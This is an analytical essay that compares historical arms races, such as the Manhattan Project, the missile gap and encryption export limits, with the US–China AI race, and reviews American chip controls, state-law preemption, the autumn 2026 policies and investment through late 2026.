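German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had acted on it. The warning also suited him, because he wanted to speed up the American programme.

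The Germans did know about as much, but they drew a different conclusion. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They also wrongly thought that anyone else was very unlikely to build one. The Americans therefore believed they were in a close race when they were not.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the United States could not safely accept this as final while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. In November 1944 an American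 mission captured papers in Strasbourg that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, considered irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. Goudsmit points out that this was eight months before the first American test, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

Work went on partly because Groves could never completely rule out a German bomb, which would have been a disaster even late in the war. But the project had also acquired a second purpose, defeating Japan. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, to justify what the project had already done. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German threat faded.

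The 1942 decision to pursue the Manhattan Project is hard to fault, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb justified a great deal of effort. But by the end of 1944 the fear of a Nazi bomb had largely gone, and work continued on the unfinished American one. That is more worrying for anyone who wants to start an AI project because of a rival. A government that plans to race only as long as its rival does would be wise to decide beforehand what evidence would make it slow down.

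Comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project have become common since 2024, when a commission of the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The main difference, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), is that private companies build AI with very little government oversight. These companies also earn money from AI, so they would have reason to continue even if governments lost interest in the race. Another difference is that the Allies had no German bomb to examine, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese developers publish.

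The risk of losing control is a bigger difference between the atomic bomb and AI. Some physicists worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues could calculate that it would not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. A bomb also has no goals, so the countries racing to build one never had to ask whether it would obey them.

### The missile gap

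In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it soon launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. A history by the CIA (1975) treats this estimate as the start of the missile gap controversy. The forecasts that followed appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970):

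| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength | Period it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan and the historian John Prados in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

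The analysts had little evidence about deployment, because American planes and spies could not cover such a large and secretive country. They decided that the Soviets could have missiles that American intelligence had not detected, and assumed that Soviet leaders would want as many as they could build. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, so the Americans' assumptions must have contributed to the error.

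Those assumptions persisted despite contrary evidence. Kaplan recalls that American intelligence had earlier forecast 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be making that many, officials concluded that Moscow had switched to missiles, and the forecast for missiles was also 500. Until 1960, the published comparisons also confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was likely to build, and compared the result with what the United States planned to build.

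Several groups benefited from the mistake. The Air Force wanted more missiles and consistently gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the gap against President Eisenhower, who could not easily refute them without revealing his secret spy planes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed. His bluff gave the Americans a reason to build more, although the historian Timothy Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, says that Khrushchev was hiding his weakness because he feared an American attack.

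Satellite photographs largely settled the missile gap question in 1961. The September estimate, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, made a "sharp downward revision". The Air Force dissented, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expecting about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. According to a later State Department document, the agencies estimated in October 1963 that 105 to 120 launchers were operational.

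The American build-up continued anyway. Two days after the revised estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a proposal for still more missiles and aircraft (*Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces*, 1961, National Security Archive). It included 150 more Minuteman ICBMs and six more submarines armed with Polaris missiles (*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*). In November, Taylor told Kennedy that the armed services thought McNamara's programme too small and a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

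An official comment in the State Department records notes that the proposed numbers stayed constant while the arguments for them changed. It suggests that McNamara may have thought they were the minimum the services would accept. But the build-up had other causes too. American bombers were vulnerable on their open bases, and McNamara wanted to be able to strike back at military targets if deterrence failed. Kennedy also heard that the Soviet Union might start a large programme later. So the false belief helped to create the build-up, which continued after the belief was corrected.

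Correcting the belief may even have been dangerous. In October 1961, the administration announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Naftali thinks the speech publicly humiliated Khrushchev and pushed him into confrontations that ended in the Cuban missile crisis, and that Kennedy could have sent him a private message instead. Other historians put more weight on Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba.

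Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is harder to count than missiles. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show how good its best model is. But published Chinese models give Americans far better evidence than they had about Soviet missiles in 1960, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about unreleased models and China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues also liken technology companies that warn of a Chinese race to superintelligence to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. The companies' warnings may still be true, but the resemblance is a reason to check them with people who do not sell AI.

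### Soviet biological weapons

False beliefs can also undermine an agreement to stop. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning them. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people.

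Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly developing such weapons too. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the United States helped to create this belief, because its double agents fed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work.

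The Soviet Union also had motives other than suspicion. Its programme was decades old, the army wanted it, and some biologists used the promise of new weapons to win money for their field. But fear of American cheating gave them all a justification. In a trust dilemma, a country has to show its rival that it is holding back. The Americans' restraint was genuine, but it did little to make the Soviet Union stop, because Soviet officials did not believe in it and could not easily check.

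Like Biopreparat, a secret AI project could pass for civilian work. For now it would be easier to find than a weapons laboratory, which can fit inside a vaccine factory, because it would need many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this could change.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and own or manage every plant that could make material for bombs. Under his plan, no country could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

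The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. Baruch's plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not succeed without Soviet consent. From Moscow's point of view, the plan would have stopped Soviet scientists before they learned to build a bomb, while the Americans kept their knowledge and, for some time, their weapons.

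This counts somewhat against the view that a large lead makes a rival more willing to agree to safety rules, though not decisively, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan. Still, a leader who makes such an offer should expect the laggard to ask which side has to give something up first.

The monopoly also gave the United States less power than one might expect. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. Some people called for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman's government rejected the idea. A state that is unwilling to attack may not be able to dominate others, even if it alone has a powerful weapon. Superintelligence could be different if it let its owner disarm rivals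 without a war, which an atomic bomb could not do.

The Americans overestimated how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the American plutonium design, which Soviet scientists copied. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that AI companies may be unable to keep their model weights from determined states without government help. The loss of the plutonium design from Los Alamos, which the army guarded, shows that government protection can fail too.

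Even so, the stolen design saved the Soviet Union only part of the work. It still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Stolen model weights, by contrast, are a finished product.

### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

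The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspections, sanctions, and alliances that let countries such as West Germany and Japan rely on American protection all helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though it is difficult to say how much. Kennedy's figures, like the early missile forecasts, were based partly on what countries could build, and many governments turned out not to want nuclear weapons. His warning may also have helped prevent the spread he feared.

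Scholars disagree about whether the slower spread of nuclear weapons made the world safer. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states could mean fewer wars, because each would deter attacks on itself. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations make mistakes, so more arsenals mean more chances of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Nuclear states have so far avoided nuclear war, which fits Waltz's view, but they have also had alarming false alerts, which fit Sagan's. Waltz's argument is of little use for AI models that anyone can download, because it concerns governments with cities to lose, and a victim cannot deter an attacker it cannot identify.

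Advanced chips limit the spread of AI as enriched uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but less tightly. A simple atomic bomb needs roughly as much fissile material now as it did in 1945, whereas a given AI capability needs less and less computing power. Each additional bomb also requires more material, so inspectors can limit the number of bombs by tracking the material. Copying a model costs almost nothing, although running the copies takes chips. Governments own nuclear arsenals, while AI companies want as many customers as possible. Nonproliferation is therefore a better precedent for delaying the spread of the ability to train frontier models than for recalling a model after its release.

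### Export limits on encryption

During the Cold War, the American government treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its secret keys were 40 bits or shorter. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications and feared that criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption to hide theirs.

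An attacker who has no better method must try the possible keys one by one, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in about eight days with borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many. Using the longer key requires almost no extra computation but makes this kind of attack hopeless, so wide access to strong encryption helps the defender far more than the attacker.

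The limits also failed to contain the technology. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not bar sending printed pages overseas. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

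Weak encryption remained in software after the rules requiring it had ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on these export-grade ciphers and then read the traffic. The restriction had harmed ordinary users, including Americans, long after it stopped serving any purpose. But wide access to strong encryption also kept police and intelligence agencies from reading some messages that would have helped them.

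Supporters of open weights can fairly cite encryption as a case where officials exaggerated the danger of spread and underestimated its value for defence. Like encryption programs, model weights are software that people can copy for free, and a national ban does not bind foreign developers. But writing an encryption program did not require a huge data centre, as training a frontier model does, so governments had no bottleneck to control. A cipher also does one job, which is mainly protective. A model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and there is no known equivalent of adding a bit to an encryption key, which doubles the attacker's work without adding to the defender's. There is also no risk of a cipher escaping its user's control, as there may be with an AI model.

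### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve work across the whole economy. He argues that the country that gains the most power is the one that adopts such a technology most widely, whether or not it led in inventing it. He therefore thinks that worries about who will invent a technology first are often misplaced. Wide adoption, which Ding calls diffusion, takes decades and depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular businesses.

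He tests this on three industrial revolutions. Between about 1780 and 1840, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could use iron machinery in different trades, although France had excellent scientists. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. From 1960 to 2000, Japan captured much of the market for semiconductors and consumer electronics, yet the United States stayed ahead because it trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

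Three cases cannot rule out other explanations. The United States also had a large population, a huge domestic market and plentiful resources, and Japan's growth stalled partly because of a financial crash. Ding is also explaining economic power over decades, so his theory is of little use for explaining a weapon's effects. The atomic bomb affected the war with Japan within weeks, without ordinary businesses adopting it.

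The main objection is that AGI might speed up its own adoption. Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of skilled people, but AI systems that could do most cognitive work might do the work of the missing engineers. They could study a company's procedures, write the software it needs and train its staff. Businesses would still have to build machinery, change their organisation and obtain permits, but adoption might take years instead of decades.

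How much a lead matters depends on how quickly countries adopt the technology. If full adoption takes 20 years, a rival that gets the same model six months later is behind by only 2.5% of the adoption period. If it takes two years, the same delay is 25%. Ding's history is therefore a good argument against panic over a six-month lead as long as people have to put AI to use, but a weaker one if AI can eventually be put to use without them.

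## United States policy and investment under the race framing

Recent US administrations have said that the United States must win an AI race with China, but they have not agreed on what winning means. Some officials want to reach AGI first, some want most of the world to use American chips and models, and some want American businesses and agencies to adopt AI fastest. Officials have therefore cited the race to justify both restricting and approving chip sales to China.

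### Chip controls and the fear of a Chinese AGI

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. Sellers need a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the controls as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for the best AI chips, aimed above all at China.

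In its announcement, the Commerce Department said that China used advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to abuse human rights. It did not mention AGI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That aim has no end point and does not depend on a belief in AGI.

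According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls also depend on someone being able to check where chips go after a sale and detect smuggling through third countries. They depend, too, on restricted companies being unable to rent equivalent computing power abroad or combine many weaker chips. The controls do not ensure these conditions themselves, and much of the later policy has tried to close these gaps.

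AGI became more important to officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that key members of the administration came to worry about AGI. Many in Washington's policy circles accepted the race framing and expected AGI to arrive suddenly. If they were right, keeping chips from China was worth almost any loss of sales.

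In its last week in January 2025, the administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the controls to most of the world. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the framework sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips. It limited how many chips most other countries could import. The framework also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but exempted open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to a data centre in many countries, but not to publish the same weights openly.

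The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, arguing that it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries. The administration did not formally repeal it until November 2026, writing in the rule that the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nobody therefore knows how well a worldwide system of chip quotas would have worked.

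The most explicit official call for a race to AGI came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body outside the administration that advises Congress. In November 2024, its leading recommendation was a Manhattan Project-like AGI programme. It proposed giving leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and giving AI the highest priority in defence purchasing. The commission can only recommend, and private companies still build the frontier models.

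### From denying chips to selling them

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan proposes fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more government use of AI, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It encourages American developers to publish open-weight models, partly because foreign businesses might build on them. But it also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, and suggests using chips that can report their location.

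Some of Trump's advisers did not believe in a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view, the United States partly succeeds when a Chinese laboratory trains its models on Nvidia's chips.

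Policy on chip sales to China has since gone back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, which the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case.

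The fees on chip sales to China are hard to explain by any version of the race framing. A payment to the Treasury does not make the chips safer if they would help China overtake the United States, and it only makes them harder to sell if selling them helps America win. Trump's interest in revenue and in bargaining with China probably explains the fees better than a theory about AI does.

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved towards restriction again, with a new rule that covers rented computing. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide computing power above a set limit to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exports of advanced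 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that meets the reporting rules. Direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial, apart from the limited case-by-case route for weaker chips.

With the limit of 750 H100s, a developer would need about seven years to perform as many operations as Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took, but less than eight months to match Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that came close to it. This assumes that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that developers get perhaps 40% of that in training, as is typical. The limit applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could stay under it by renting chips in several unconnected places. The rule is therefore a bigger obstacle to a Chinese developer that wants to train on the scale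 of the American leaders than to one that wants to copy last year's frontier cheaply. It would also hurt a developer that needs foreign chips for experiments or to serve many customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in its announcement that the United States wants both global adoption of American technology and protection against threats to national security (BIS, 2026). It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. A government can pursue both aims, but exporting a particular chip may advance the first while undermining the second.

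### Three ways to win, and the chips each would sell

Suppose American developers use ten units of computing power, and Chinese developers use one unit of Chinese-made chips. If Nvidia then sells China one more unit, the American advantage falls from 10:1 to 5:1, a serious loss in a race to AGI. But the American-made share of the two countries' computing power rises from 91% to 92%, a small gain for anyone who wants the world to run on American technology. If Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, American developers would get one unit less, and their advantage would fall to 4.5:1.

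| What winning means | Chip policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Keep chips, rented computing and chipmaking equipment from China, even at a high cost in lost sales |
| Having most of the world use American technology | Sell widely, perhaps including older chips to China, so that customers do not switch to Chinese suppliers |
| Adopting AI fastest at home | Put American buyers first when chips are scarce, and otherwise worry more about electricity, skills and data centres |

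Supporters of selling to China can answer that American chips would replace Chinese ones instead of adding to them. If the sale replaced all the Chinese-made chips in the example, China would still have one unit, the advantage would stay at 10 to 1, and American chips would have the whole market. Trump made a simple version of this argument in November 2026, saying that if America did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

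The argument is weak in the short run. McGuire's estimate that Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 suggests that China cannot yet make nearly enough chips, so most imported chips would add to its supply rather than replace Chinese ones. In the longer run, losing sales to Nvidia could slow Chinese chipmakers. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the H20 in 2025, after Washington had allowed it, so China seems to want its own chips whether or not America sells it any.

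The best chip export policy for American adoption depends on what is in short supply. If a shortage of chips is holding back American hospitals or factories, each exported chip makes that shortage worse. If the shortage is of engineers or electricity, as Ding's theory and the disputes over data centres would suggest, allowing or blocking exports makes very little difference to American adopters.

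The administration has not chosen between these aims. Within a week of exempting American companies from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, Trump said he would not let those companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The exemption helps spread American technology, whereas a ban on building abroad would keep more of it at home. KJZZ also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips" but would accept selling none.

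### The race as an argument against state laws

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have also cited the race with China. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them.

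A year later Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds.

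The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a larger task force, which the department announced in November, will take over that work and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits about AI. The larger task force will also pursue foreign states and criminals who misuse AI. Its founding memorandum cites the president's directive that America continue to lead the world in AI.

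How much state laws would help China depends on what they require. Scott Alexander estimates that typical safety rules would shorten the American lead by only a matter of days. A better argument for overriding state laws is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. This is an argument for a single federal law, and it would be equally strong if China had no AI industry.

### The policies of autumn 2026

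On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies promised strong internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run these controls, cooperation with outside auditors, and an independent board to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The companies plan to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the board to meet by 31 January 2027, so the accord will be hard to judge before then.

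The accord can be consistent with a belief in the race, since voluntary controls let companies take some precautions without a regulator who might slow them down. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and prioritized staying ahead of China. On the day of the accord, he told industry executives, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead." A government that believed this could accept some delay for safety, but Trump drew the opposite conclusion. Qian similarly found in Washington that no lead ever seemed large enough.

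Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order that evening. According to the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, America stands "at the forefront" of a technological revolution and the old name no longer adequately describes today's systems. Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor reputation, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

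Official promises to lead in superintelligence are poor evidence that the government is trying to build systems far beyond human ability, because the new name covers all AI. Foreign governments may still take these promises literally.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group will coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead and will answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would leave risk management mainly to the industry.

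Clayton made the race argument to the Journal in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. "The risk of not being first is high," he said. He argued that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries, while coming first would help the United States deal with them. Amodei and Buchanan make a similar argument for a lead, but they also propose using some of that lead for safety. Clayton did not include this proposal or specify what the country should be first to do.

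The same administration was also talking to China. In September, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent said the two countries would have a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

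Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he has often warned such rules could hold his country back in its race with China. The next day he said in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would require or when the two sides would negotiate them.

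These positions can be consistent. Someone who fears losing a race has good reason to prefer rules that bind the main rival over global rules that might bind America more tightly than China. But the talks have not stopped the contest over chips. Washington issued its rule on rented computing a few days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The dialogue would be stronger evidence of restraint if either side had given something up for it.

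Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but agreed to them in November, which is a change, though only in words. KJZZ notes that he faced a growing number of technology outages at home, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, visible accidents may weaken the race argument more than criticism does.

### Where the money comes from

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The real gap is smaller, because private investment leaves out Chinese state funds and what large companies spend on their own data centres. American companies spend a great deal on these too. Tom's Hardware counted about $410 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 and plans for about $725 billion in 2026.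 (These sums should not be added to the Stanford figure, since a start-up may spend its investors' money on renting the same servers.)

Direct government spending on AI is tiny compared with private investment. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 request is less than 1% of American private AI investment in 2025. If belief in a race with China is behind the spending boom, it must work mainly through private decisions or through policies that make it easier to build.

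Expected revenue explains a good part of the boom. If the equipment the four companies plan to buy in 2026 lasted six years on average, they would have to earn about $120 billion a year from it just to recover its cost, before paying for staff and electricity. Winning a national race would not cover these costs, so shareholders must expect revenue from customers to do so. They have some reason to expect this, since OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to over $20 billion in a year, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). But that revenue is still small beside the spending, and much of the investment is a bet on future growth.

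Rivalry between American companies adds to the pressure to invest. Their best models are often only weeks apart, so a company that stopped buying chips would lose customers to its American competitors long before Chinese developers overtook it. This would be true even if China had no AI laboratories. Each company may also reason that wasting money by building too much is a smaller risk than building too little, which could mean losing the whole market.

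The timing of investment also suggests that fear of China was not the main reason for it. American officials and executives began to warn of an AI race with China in about 2017, but the largest increases in spending followed ChatGPT, which showed that many people wanted to use the technology. In late January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in a day as investors took in how good DeepSeek's new model was. If fear of China were the main reason to buy chips, a strong Chinese model should have raised expectations of chip sales. Investors seem to have worried instead that developers would need fewer chips. The big companies still kept increasing their spending.

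Some investors do bet on the race. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States had to build enormous computing clusters to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. But his essay also predicted that AI would become extremely capable very soon, which would be a reason to buy the same shares even without competition from China.

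The race argument probably affects investment more through government. OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the Trump administration to help speed up data-centre construction, and the administration has promised faster permits. After the 2026 midterm elections, in which voters from both parties showed opposition to unlimited data-centre growth, Trump urged communities to demand payment from the companies rather than turn them away. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much less companies would build without this support. A large boom would probably have happened anyway, but in somewhat different places and with more local resistance.

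### Who promoted the race, and whether it mattered

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Transformer traces this message through eight years of testimony, lobbying and advertising. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements in 2025 saying America had to protect its competitive edge.

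OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration before the AI Action Plan is especially useful evidence because outsiders can compare it with the plan. In it, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and uses the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The Action Plan included the first two but did not mention copyright, so appealing to China was evidently not enough by itself to get OpenAI everything it asked for. OpenAI may not have persuaded the administration of much, since it already wanted to build and deregulate.

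In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies with opposite interests both appeal to the race. Anthropic says America will win by keeping chips from China, and Nvidia has said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described what she called an open secret in Washington: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Since belief in a race can support either position, it cannot explain by itself why a government chooses one over the other. But it makes some positions harder to defend, such as slowing down at home or accepting a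 Chinese lead.

Personal connections may explain more. Transformer cites Wired reporting that traces the 2022 chip controls to a few officials who had worked together, including Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, supported two research organisations that shaped the debate and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. Under Trump, the officials in charge have come from venture capital and technology companies. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against regulation.

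Influence is hard to distinguish from agreement here, because a president who already dislikes regulation will appoint advisers who dislike it too, and companies will give money to politicians who share their views. Any influence Nvidia gained by donating to Trump's inauguration fund did not secure a consistent policy. The company gave $1 million, as did several other technology companies, and three months later the administration blocked its H20 sales. Nvidia then got much of what it wanted, but faced new restrictions in November 2026, shortly after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive.

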